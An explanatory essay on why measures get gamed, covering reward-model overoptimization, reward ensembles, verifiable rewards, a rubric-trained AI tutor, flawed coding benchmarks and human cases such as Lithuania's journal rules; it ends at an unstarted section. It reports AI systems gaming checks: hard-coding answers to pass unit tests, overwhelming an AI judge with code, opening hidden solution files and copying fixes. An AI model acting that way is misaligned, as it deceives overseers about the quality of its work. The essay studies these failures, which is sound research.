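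| Answers to choose from | Gold score if β = 0.25 | Gold score if β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.66 |

With the larger β, choosing from more than about 150 answers makes the result worse, though the best of 60,000 is still better than a single answer. With the smaller β, the score is still rising at 60,000.

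The best-of-n formula was chosen using results up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted well when tested up to n = 60,000. With best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, while with reinforcement learning α stayed about the same and only β changed. Larger proxies generally led to higher gold scores, and the curves were regular enough to predict the peak for a given proxy size.

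More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Training on the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, while four times as much new data improved it substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that this earlier work found no explicit law for how the amount of data affects the results. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so the larger one did not exploit the proxy sooner.

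Noise like that in the hiring example can't explain the fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors were of a different kind or that other mechanisms also contributed.

The experiment's main limitation is that the gold model is right by definition. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a small network imitates a larger one, but not what happens when people's own judgements are mistaken.

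Some later training methods use people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, found that quality still rose and then fell with these methods. The same formula fitted the results, but a different curve fitted about as well, so the exact formula may not matter much.

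### Five reward models instead of one

Several reward models may not all be wrong about an answer in the same way. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the use of several models in a close copy of Gao and colleagues' experiment. The researchers trained five reward models on the same data, each with different random starting values and a different data order. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises answers the models disagree about.

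Here is an invented example, with half the variance as the penalty:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad, but fools one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Bad, but fools all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Averaging the models' scores ranks the answer that one model overrates above the good answer, while the two cautious methods do not. All three methods select the answer that every model overrates.

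In the experiments, the cautious methods showed no decline even when choosing from 12,500 answers. The researchers also mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, taking the simple mean still led to a decline. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

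Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic about ensembles after testing them with real human preferences. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and made five reward models from each, 25 in all. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The smallest ones for judging summaries, for example, averaged 65.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 outputs, they chose different outputs more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made them disagree more, so their similar test accuracy was a poor guide to how they would behave under optimisation.

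Ensembles of reward models again did better than single reward models, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs, but they did not correct errors that all the members shared. For example, models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

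*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, optimising it approaches optimising the average of its members' rewards. If the members' errors cancel out, that average is the true reward, but any bias they share remains. Suppose each model's error has a shared part and an independent part, each with a variance of 1. Averaging five models reduces the total variance from 2 to 1.2, but adding more models can't reduce it below 1.

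The two experiments are therefore compatible. Coste and colleagues added random mislabelling, which is likely to affect different reward models differently. And if people tend to prefer long answers for bad reasons, that preference can't count as an error in an experiment where a gold model's preferences are taken as the truth.

### Replacing learned rewards with automatic checks

For some tasks, developers don't need a reward model, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run code against unit tests (short programs that check what the code does), or check each step of a formal proof. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits it with driving recent progress in reasoning models.

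*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this removes reward-model error. The only failure left is an answer that passes the check without being correct. How serious that is depends on the check. A proof checker covers every step, so a proof that passes is correct as long as the theorem was stated correctly. Unit tests only sample what a program does, much as the 20-word spelling test samples a syllabus. If three tests check a program that should sort any list, a program that just stores the three expected answers will pass. The hollow implementations in the 2,243 recorded runs mentioned earlier were failures of this sort.

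Many automatic checks also include a language model as a judge, which brings back some of the old problem. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, used its checking program as a reward in training. On search tasks, which should require the agent to write only one output, the agent learned to fill that output with increasingly complex code. This overwhelmed the judge, which passed answers it should have failed. Adding a general check on style stopped the exploit. People can usually read a faulty automatic check and change it, which is one advantage over a reward model, whose errors are spread over millions of parameters.

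*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* points out that most studies infer gaming from later tests or isolated examples, because nobody knows the true reward for each output. Its experiment used tasks where a program could calculate exactly whether a decision was right and whether the model had reached it for the right reason. The researchers trained models with seven checks, each with a fault at one stage. One of these, a proxy for whether the model had sufficient grounds for its decision, lowered the true reward compared with exact checking in every repeat, and significantly in most. A second faulty check of a different design did more damage. When only the right decision was rewarded, models soon earned nearly all the available reward and had little left to learn from.

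Another way to measure gaming is to plant loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes adding known exploits to a task and automatically recording each time an agent uses one, for example by opening a hidden file that contains the solution. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies this to tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The method gives an exact count of how often agents use the planted loopholes, which neither human reviewers nor AI judges can guarantee, but it can't count the use of loopholes that the designers didn't know about.

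### A tutor trained on a teaching rubric

Programs can't check most kinds of work against a correct answer, so developers may instead use a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring each part of an answer. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) built such a rubric for AI tutors, trained a model to score well on it, and asked educators whether the teaching had improved.

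Each case described a learner in about 100 words, and the tutor had to plan five activities. For each activity, it made five choices with four options each, such as how much support to give and whether the learner should practise or connect ideas. Tables drawn from theories of learning scored each choice from −1 to +1 for how well it suited the learner. The final score was the average of the 25 scores.

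The researchers first tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 2,000 cases, and its average score was +0.29. They chose the 30 lowest-scoring cases to correct and the eight highest-scoring cases as controls. Gemini's parameters are not public, so the researchers trained a different model, Qwen3-32B, on the highest-scoring choices for 589 cases, including those 30.

Thirty-one educators, all graduate students with earlier degrees in education, rated the plans from 1 to 5 in two rounds, several weeks apart. In the first round, they rated Gemini's plans. In the second, the trained model's plans replaced Gemini's for the 30 cases, while the controls stayed the same. The educators did not know about the rubric or which plans had changed.

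| Cases | Rubric score before | Rubric score after | Educators' rating before | Educators' rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 corrected cases | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 controls | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The ratings for the controls stayed steady, which suggests that the educators had not become stricter. The switch from Gemini to Qwen doesn't seem to be the cause either, because before training Qwen scored +0.06 on the same 30 cases and varied its activities about as much as Gemini did.

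The trained model got its higher score by making the same five choices for all five activities. For one beginner, practice might score 0.8, explanation 0.6 and a group project 0.1. Two explanations, two rounds of practice and a project would then average 0.58, while five rounds of practice would average 0.8. Because the rubric scores each activity separately and as if the learner never changed, repeating the best activity always gives the highest possible score. More accurate tables might change which activity gets repeated, but a varied plan still wouldn't score higher than repeating the best one.

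The model repeated itself in this way in every case, including 200 it had not seen in training. On those 200, it also chose the same kind of thinking task, repeated practice, for every learner. The score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall score rose because the other four choices improved. Correcting only one of the five choices at a time kept the activities varied but achieved at most about a third of the gain.

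Some educators noticed the repetition. Human coders found complaints about monotony in 19 to 25 per cent of comments on the weakest aspect of the corrected plans, and in at most 3 per cent of those on the original plans. Educators who complained of monotony gave an average rating of 2.2, compared with 3.2 from the others.

Repetition may not explain the whole fall in ratings. The training examples used stock descriptions of each activity, and the trained model copied them word for word in 748 of 750 descriptions. Its plans therefore hardly mentioned the learner. The study doesn't separate the effect of these generic descriptions from that of the repeated choices, and no educator rated Qwen's plans from before training. The educators also saw only cases the model had trained on.

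The researchers then changed the rubric to allow for learning. In the new version, the learner moved up a stage every two activities and counted as informed about the subject from the third. Repeating one activity was now seldom the best strategy. When the researchers rescored the existing plans, the corrected plans' advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07. When they assumed faster or slower learning, it ranged from −0.02 to +0.15, and the negative value was not statistically significant. The new scores predicted the educators' ratings no better than the old ones.

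This shows that a more realistic score would still have failed to detect the harm. The researchers didn't train a model on that score, so the result doesn't show what such a model would do. The new version may also have had little chance of success, because the written cases contained almost no information about the learner's stage. Neither model could reliably identify the stage, nor could a simple statistical classifier.

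Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a valid measure may be unsafe to optimise. That is true of averages like this one, but the study gives little evidence that educators would have considered the rubric valid. Even before training, its scores had no significant relationship with their ratings. Ninety per cent of those ratings were 4 or 5, so the educators may have had too little variation to work with, or the rubric may never have measured what they cared about. The researchers' most useful recommendation is to work out what a perfect score would look like and publish it with the measure, which would have revealed the problem here before any training.

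### One coding benchmark and its replacements

Developers can put optimisation pressure on a benchmark without training on it, because they choose between versions of a model by their scores on it and advertise the best scores. SWE-bench, a test of how well AI models fix software, has had several successors since 2023.

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real problem reported in one of 12 public Python projects. The model sees the report and the code as it was at the time, and has to fix the problem without seeing the tests. OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that some of the original tests rejected correct fixes and some reports were too vague. In 2024, the company had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI, a research group,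 most of these 500 were simple bug fixes.

By February 2026, the best score had risen to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. For example, some tests required a specific function name that was not in the problem report. Models had also seen some of the answers in training. For certain tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or details of the problem report word for word.

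By June, the best score R&D World (2026) listed was 95.5 per cent, for Anthropic's Mythos 5. If this covered all 500 tasks, the model must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly. It may have memorised the answers, though a stronger model may also be better at guessing unstated requirements.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had built with longer and more realistic tasks. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI found fewer signs that models had memorised these tasks, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

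The best score on the new benchmark rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Most had the same kinds of fault as before, such as tests that demanded unstated details or descriptions that left out requirements. Others had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models were copying solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

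Some of the rise was probably real progress, since models also improved on other tests. But if 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3 per cent must include at least ten percentage points from broken tasks.

Scores for the same two models on different benchmarks show how much the choice of benchmark matters. The figures for FrontierCode, a harder test from the company Cognition, come from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

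| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | about 80% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 13.4% |

All three rank the models in the same order, as new image tests did with older programs, but they give very different impressions of how much work a model can do unaided.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Passing the tests is a proxy for writing code that a project would use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked this proxy in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) written by AI models. The maintainers came from three SWE-bench Verified projects and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

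The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, but approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. If a model's changes passed the tests 60 per cent of the time and the maintainers approved 24.5 per cent, its adjusted approval rate would be 36 per cent.

On average, the adjusted approval rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke different parts of the code or did not fix the problem. Counting as accepted every change that the maintainers rated at least 80 per cent of the way to acceptance gave similar results, so the need for minor revisions did not explain the whole gap.

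METR does not conclude that the models could not produce acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026.

The study is also weak evidence that optimisation caused the gap. If developers had increasingly aimed at the tests, the gap should have grown over time. Approval rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than test results, but this estimate has a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. The tests may have left out code quality from the beginning.

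METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often the tests reject good work. METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. But OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests should be more common. A test can also be unfair even when the change it rejected was wrong.

### Benchmarks written for the purpose

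OpenAI blamed many of the faults on the use of old project records, which people had written to work together, not to test a model. Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid this. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) gives models instructions that are more like messages between colleagues. An AI agent then follows recipes from experts to write tests that suit each solution, so a correct program doesn't need to use a particular function name. The benchmark also scores code quality, which METR had found that earlier tests missed.

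For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) instead had working engineers write 100 new tasks, each with its own grading program. The reference solution had to score 1 and the unchanged code 0. Nearly half of the tasks also came with other trial solutions, including lazy ones and deliberate attempts to cheat, which the grader had to classify correctly. These graders were therefore tested against cheating before any model took the test, but only against the kinds of cheating the engineers thought of. Pigott published 24 tasks and kept 76 private.

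Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 63.7 per cent, too close to separate statistically, while the weakest of the seven models scored around 32 per cent. Pigott chose the final tasks because current models performed poorly on them. Some of their failures were probably bad luck, so part of any later improvement could be regression to the mean, as when companies adopted EVA after an unusually good run. The benchmark appeared only in November 2026, so developers have had little time to optimise for it.

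## Why does a new measure often fail like the old one?

Whether a new measure keeps working depends partly on things that replacing the old one doesn't change, such as who wants a high score, how much they gain from it and what they can do to get it.

### The same teachers with a new test

In the three-task example, teachers could explain, give feedback or drill test tricks, and the drilling left the school with only half of the attainable surplus. Suppose the school switches to a test that makes the old tricks useless but includes an essay. Teachers can now raise marks by having pupils memorise stock paragraphs, and a unit of effort on this adds 5 points, as drilling did. With stock paragraphs as a fourth task, the value weights are d = (3, 4, 0, 0) and the new test's weights are y = (3, 4, 0, 5). The squared cosine between d and y is 25²/(25 × 50) = 0.5, so the school still gets half of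 the attainable surplus.

If stock paragraphs add only 2.5 points, the share rises to 25²/(25 × 31.25), or 80 per cent, entirely because the loophole is smaller.

| What the school rewards | Share of the attainable surplus, with the best bonus |
|---|---|
| Old test | 50% |
| New test, different trick worth as much | 50% |
| New test, different trick worth half as much | 80% |
| Average of two tests with different tricks, each worth as much as before | 67% |
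| Average of two tests with the same trick | 50% |

Using both tests can therefore work better than replacing the old one, because a trick that works on only one test then affects only half of the score. This doesn't help if the same trick works on both, just as adding reward models to an ensemble doesn't remove an error they all share.

Any new test can look excellent for a while. Until teachers discover the stock paragraphs, they put all their effort into explaining and feedback, and a bonus of 1 per point gives the school the full surplus of 12.5. After the discovery, the same bonus gives a surplus of zero.

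A trial period may not reveal how people will game a new measure. Meyer's *Rethinking Performance Measurement* quotes an exchange in which the accounting scholar Robert Kaplan suggests that firms run new measures for several months, or even a year, before linking them to pay. That should expose bad data, but teachers have little reason to look for stock paragraphs until scores affect their pay.

### How exact would a replacement have to be?

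The school might hope to find a test with no tricks at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied the equivalent hope for AI systems. A *policy* is a rule for what a system does in each situation, and it may leave some choices to chance. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total rewards that policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

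J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*, and improving a policy by one reward function never makes it worse by the other.

Their main theorem covers all policies in any environment with finitely many situations and actions. It shows that a proxy is hackable if it ranks policies even slightly differently from the true reward, unless one of the two gives every policy the same value and so can't guide the choice between policies.

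The reason resembles Baker's angle. A policy's total reward is the sum of the rewards for every action in every situation, each multiplied by how often the policy leads to it, usually with later occasions counting for less. Each reward function therefore defines a direction of improvement. If two reward functions' directions differ even slightly, and policies can vary freely, some small change to the policy will raise one total and lower the other.

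Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot as an example. Its owner values three clean rooms equally, at 1 each, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, it has eight possible policies, and the proxy never ranks a worse one above a better one. This can fail if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half of the time, earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the owner's true scale. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true scale, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

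Limiting a system to a finite list of policies can therefore help. A finite list always allows some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy leads to each situation and action, don't all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues published the proof without this condition, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added it. Two policies never meet the condition, because any two points lie on a line. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that a proxy can still be unhackable with just two policies, the one that scores best on the proxy and a reference policy, but this means only that the proxy doesn't reverse the true reward's ranking of those two.

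A proxy can still be unsafe when the list of policies is finite. For example, if the owner's proxy counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. The theorem also still applies if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, because those policies can still vary in every direction.

The theorem sets a very strict standard. The improved school test, which gets 80 per cent of the surplus, would still count as hackable. So would a proxy whose only flaw was failing to reward some wonderful behaviour that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a system that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice, and cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led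 to hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a perfect replacement, but it doesn't imply that all imperfect measures are equally bad.

### Cheap, quick measures miss the same things

Organisations usually need a new measure to be as cheap and quick as the old one, which rules out many of the most different alternatives. Courty and Marschke describe this trade-off in American job training, where the goal was to raise people's earnings for the rest of their working lives, but managers needed results within months.

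Suppose help with job applications raises a trainee's earnings by $100 a month for one year, while a nursing course adds nothing in the first year and then $200 a month for ten years. The course adds $24,000 in total and the help with applications adds $1,200. But a measure taken on the last day of training, after three months or after six months will favour the help with applications. Replacing one of these measures with another would leave the main error in place, because all of them are taken before the course starts to raise earnings.

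Companies can partly get around this constraint because a share price reflects what investors expect a firm to earn. Courty and Marschke point out that job training has no equivalent. In other fields, technology sometimes removes the constraint, as fuel meters did for cars.

### Who finds the loophole first?

Courty and Marschke argue that the people who run a programme every day learn how to influence its performance figures, while the officials who design the measures are too far from that work to know how. In *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems*, they model a designer who discovers how people respond to a measure only after introducing it, and then adjusts it.

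A new measure makes old tricks obsolete, and at first nobody may know its weaknesses, but the people it scores have more chances to find them. *Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020) describes workers who learn by neglecting part of their job and seeing whether anyone notices. It cites General Electric's peer-rating system, which distinguished good managers from bad ones for its first few years, until employees learned to arrange good ratings for everyone.

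This explains why a new measure often works at first and then gets worse, but not how much worse it gets. That depends on the size of the loophole people eventually find.

### Measures that run down

Some measures stop being useful because everyone scores about the same. Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta, two management scholars, described this running down in 1994. Van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, summarise the four causes they gave:

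- *Positive learning*: people get better at the work, so few still do badly.
- *Perverse learning*: people find out what the measure covers and manipulate it.
- *Selection*: better performers replace the worst ones.
- *Suppression*: people ignore differences in performance.

When differences in people's scores shrink because of positive learning and selection, the measure may have done its job. In *The Secrets That Lay Behind Improved Corporate Performance* (Business Standard, 1997), Meyer gives the example of baseball, where the gap between the best and worst batting averages has shrunk greatly since the 1870s, probably because clubs select and train players better. But gaming also shrinks differences, and Meyer reports that managers usually look for a new measure on which people still differ without trying to find out which has happened.

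Giving people different scores is a weak reason to choose a measure, because random numbers would do that too. The new measure may also concern something different from the old one. In *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, Meyer notes that profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and efficiency are only weakly correlated across firms, and sometimes negatively. A firm that switches from one to another may be changing its goal without deciding to. This can be an improvement, as when hospitals moved from counting occupied beds to recording illness and death rates for particular diseases.

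Frequent changes of measure don't seem to have satisfied management accountants. In seven American surveys between 1992 and 2001, 33 to 43 per cent of them rated their performance measures as poor or less than adequate, with no clear trend, although firms were changing their measures rapidly. These ratings are only opinions, and the measures might have got worse without the changes.

A measure can also fail without anyone gaming it. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe how the share of crimes solved by the Dutch police fell even as the police caught more offenders and the courts punished more. One reason was that more offenders were committing crimes in groups, so catching five vandals might solve only one crime. A new measure was probably the right answer there, since the old one made the police look worse than they were.

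### Lithuania's journal rules

Dagienė (2025), in *Quantitative research assessment and its unintended consequences*, uses policy documents, publication records and 57 interviews to trace one series of replacement measures. From 2006, Lithuania distributed state research money by a formula that gave the most points to articles in journals listed in Web of Science, an international database. The government wanted researchers to publish abroad. But from about 2009, many Lithuanian journals joined the database, and universities could earn money by publishing their own staff's articles in them.

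In 2010, the Lithuanian government added citation thresholds. A journal's average citations had to exceed 20 per cent of the average for its field, and more than 20 per cent of its citations had to come from journals that were themselves above average. Most Lithuanian journals failed this test. In 2011, newspaper articles accused universities of inflating citations, and one described an instruction to staff on which publications to cite. Universities admitted manipulation and promised to change, but a 2014 article reported that the practices had continued.

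In 2015, the government simplified the thresholds and introduced lists of suspended journals, whose articles would earn nothing. Dagienė found that many journals were listed for only one year, and universities came to see the rule as a lottery. Some researchers carried on as before, while others moved to foreign journals, often those of MDPI, a large publisher that some researchers consider controversial. The government stopped issuing the lists in 2020.

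All these rules judged an article by its journal, and the expert panels did not assess individual articles, so none of them measured an article's own quality. Lithuania's output in the database grew substantially, so the policy achieved part of its aim, but we can't tell from Dagienė's data whether the research improved.

*Insular policy feedback*, published in Leiden Madtrics, explains why such measures persist. Governments have to justify how they distribute money, and numbers make decisions look fair and transparent. In a small country, the same senior academics do the research, run the universities, sit on the panels and help write the rules, so they can adapt to a change almost at once. *Incentivising, excluding, and enduring* (Dagienė, Larivière and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reformers must change who controls the measures as well as the measures themselves.

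That seems a plausible account of Lithuania, but we can't tell from one country how much the overlap mattered. American job-training centres also learned to game measures that a distant department had written. Overlapping roles may speed up the cycle without being necessary for it.

### When replacement does help

A new measure can bring a lasting gain if it is closer to the goal than the old one, as Britain's inflation target and Europe's newer car test were. Closing a known loophole also helps if the next-best way to game the measure is less rewarding, as it was under the 90-day rule in job training. To predict the benefit, a designer has to compare the old loophole with whatever people will turn to next, which is usually the hardest thing to know.

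A designer can try to change the measure faster than people adapt. Suppose teachers need a full year to discover a new test's trick. A school that introduces a different test every year can safely pay a bonus of 1 and get a surplus of 12.5. Keeping one test and paying the best bonus for it gives a surplus of 6.25, so changing the test every year is worthwhile if each new test costs less than the difference, which is also 6.25. If teachers find the trick within weeks, most of the benefit disappears.

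Li and colleagues show that the threat of replacing a measure may be enough to discourage workers from gaming it. In their model, a job has two tasks, and each measure is more sensitive to one of them, but nobody knows which at first. A worker who neglects one task without being caught learns which task matters more to the measure, and can exploit that knowledge until the firm changes the measure.

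As a simplified example, suppose this knowledge is worth 10 a month to a worker, and trying to get it carries an expected penalty of 20. If the firm has a 20 per cent chance of replacing the measure at the end of each month, the knowledge stays useful for four more months on average and is worth 40, so the worker will try to get it. If the chance is 50 per cent, the knowledge stays useful for one more month on average and is worth 10, so the worker won't try.

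The best policy in the full model depends on how much the firm and the worker value their future together, because the firm's promise of a bonus is credible only if it has something to lose by breaking it:

| Situation | Best policy |
|---|---|
| The future matters a great deal, so the firm can credibly promise a strong bonus | Keep the same measure |
| The future matters moderately, and replacement is not too expensive | Replace the measure at random times |
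| The future matters very little | End the relationship, because no incentive will work |
| Workers mostly learn the loophole just by doing the job | Keep the measure for a fixed time, then replace it |

Random replacement works in the model because it makes knowledge of the loophole less valuable. Lithuania's suspensions were unpredictable too, but they left most of the reward in place. The panels rejected about a third of the 2,968 Lithuanian articles that appeared in the suspended journals between 2012 and 2019, so universities could submit everything and collect money for the rest.

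Besides the work of designing a new measure, frequent change makes results harder to compare over time and means honest people have to learn new rules. Meyer lists stability as a property of an ideal measure because it keeps people's attention on long-term goals, whereas van Thiel and Leeuw warn that indicators that never change make the problem worse. Whether frequent change or no change is the greater risk probably depends on how quickly people learn to game the measure.

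Replacing a measure too often can make it harder to introduce a better one later. In Lithuania, academics challenged almost every major change in court. Judges developed a principle of "legitimate expectations", which required policy to be consistent and predictable, and officials became reluctant to change anything.

Preparing early can at least shorten the delay. Meyer describes the distribution arm of an electronics manufacturer that was considering replacements for its measures while it was introducing them. Courty and Marschke recommend a long period of monitoring after any new measure begins, though they warn that this may be expensive.

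## Can the link itself be restored, and does that work better?

A school whose teachers drill test tricks can keep its test and try to repair the link between scores and learning. It could combine the test with other work so that good teaching is rewarded more than tricks, give the scores less weight because it expects gaming, or keep comparing them with what pupils know. All of these require information about how people raise their scores or what the scores still measure, which often only an experiment can provide.

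### Two bad measures that work together

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask how an evaluator who sees only results can get people to put their effort into useful work. In their main example, a student's grade depends on a test and homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each, an hour preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test, and an hour looking up answers adds 3 points to the homework.

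An hour of cheating raises a student's test score more than an hour of studying does, and an hour of copying does the same for the homework score. But if the test and homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. A student who wants the best grade will therefore spend every hour studying. The same is true for any weight on the test between one third and two thirds. If the test counts for 80 per cent, the student will cheat instead, because an hour of cheating then adds 2.4 points.

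If cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour, no weights will get the student to study at all. The student could replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 12 minutes to spare. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the same holds under any rule that rewards higher marks. The teacher could add a third assignment, such as a presentation, where an hour of study also earns 2 points and cheating takes a separate method. Matching an hour of study would then take 72 minutes of cheating, so equal weights would make studying worthwhile again.

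They prove in general that if any rule that rewards better results can induce a given mix of effort, a weighted sum of the results can too, and a computer can find the weights efficiently. So if no weights work, no other rule of this kind will, and the teacher has to change the assignments or make cheating less productive.

Averaging two tests helped the school less in the three-task example, raising the share of the attainable surplus only from 50 to 67 per cent. In that model, the first few minutes spent on any trick are almost no burden to the teacher, so some gaming is always worthwhile. Here every hour is equally burdensome, so a small difference in reward shifts all the student's effort. Real students probably fall somewhere between the two models.

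The teacher also has to know how much an hour of each activity adds to each mark, and the student has to understand the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this work to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who may not fully understand the rule or what their effort will achieve.

### Does the maths club teach maths?

The teacher in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example already knows that studying is worth encouraging and cheating is not, but often nobody knows which activities help. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that any procedure for designing rules that encourage real improvement must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem.

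Suppose that, in a school's records, what pupils learn in a term equals 2 × P + 3 × M, where P is weekly hours of practice and M is the number of maths club meetings they attend each month. Practice causes learning, but the club might either teach maths or just attract keen pupils who would have learned more anyway, and the records would look the same in both cases.

The school now rewards pupils on a score with the same formula, 2P + 3M. Each pupil gains 1 for every point, and raising either activity by x takes x²/2 in effort. Pupils therefore add 2 hours of practice and 3 meetings, and their scores rise by 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13. The school could instead reward practice alone.

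| What the school rewards | Rise in score | Rise in learning if the club teaches | Rise in learning if it only attracts keen pupils | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice and club meetings | 13 | 13 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Practice only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If the club teaches maths, each pupil learns 9 units less when the score leaves it out. If it doesn't, including it wastes 4.5 units of effort. To choose well, the school has to find out whether the club teaches maths, for example by allocating places at random, as CAST's investigators did with their drugs.

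Dropping club meetings from the score also makes it a worse predictor of learning. If practice and keenness vary equally and independently, practice alone explains only 4/13, or 31 per cent, of the variation in learning. A college that selects pupils from old records without announcing it should therefore count club meetings, even if the club teaches nothing.

### Allowing for the gaming in advance

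A lender mainly wants to predict who will repay, so it may not care whether its rule improves anyone. It can work out how people will respond to each possible rule and choose the one that predicts best after they have responded.

In the earlier example of colleges and gamed scores, with stakes of 2, the colleges' best response was to count each extra test point as half a point of natural score. Frankel and Kartik show that someone who can commit to a rule in advance should put even less weight on data that people can manipulate, because people then manipulate it less.

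If b is the weight and w the stakes, the colleges' average squared error is (1 − b)² + w²b⁴. The first term comes from understating real differences between pupils, and the second from gaming. With w = 2, a weight of 0.5 gives an error of 0.50, and the best weight, about 0.42, gives 0.46. But once pupils have cut back their gaming, colleges would predict better with a weight of 0.59. If pupils expect colleges to raise the weight afterwards, they won't cut back. Competing lenders or colleges may find it hard to keep to the lower weight, whereas a government or a search company can set one rule and keep to it.

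### The experiment in Nairobi

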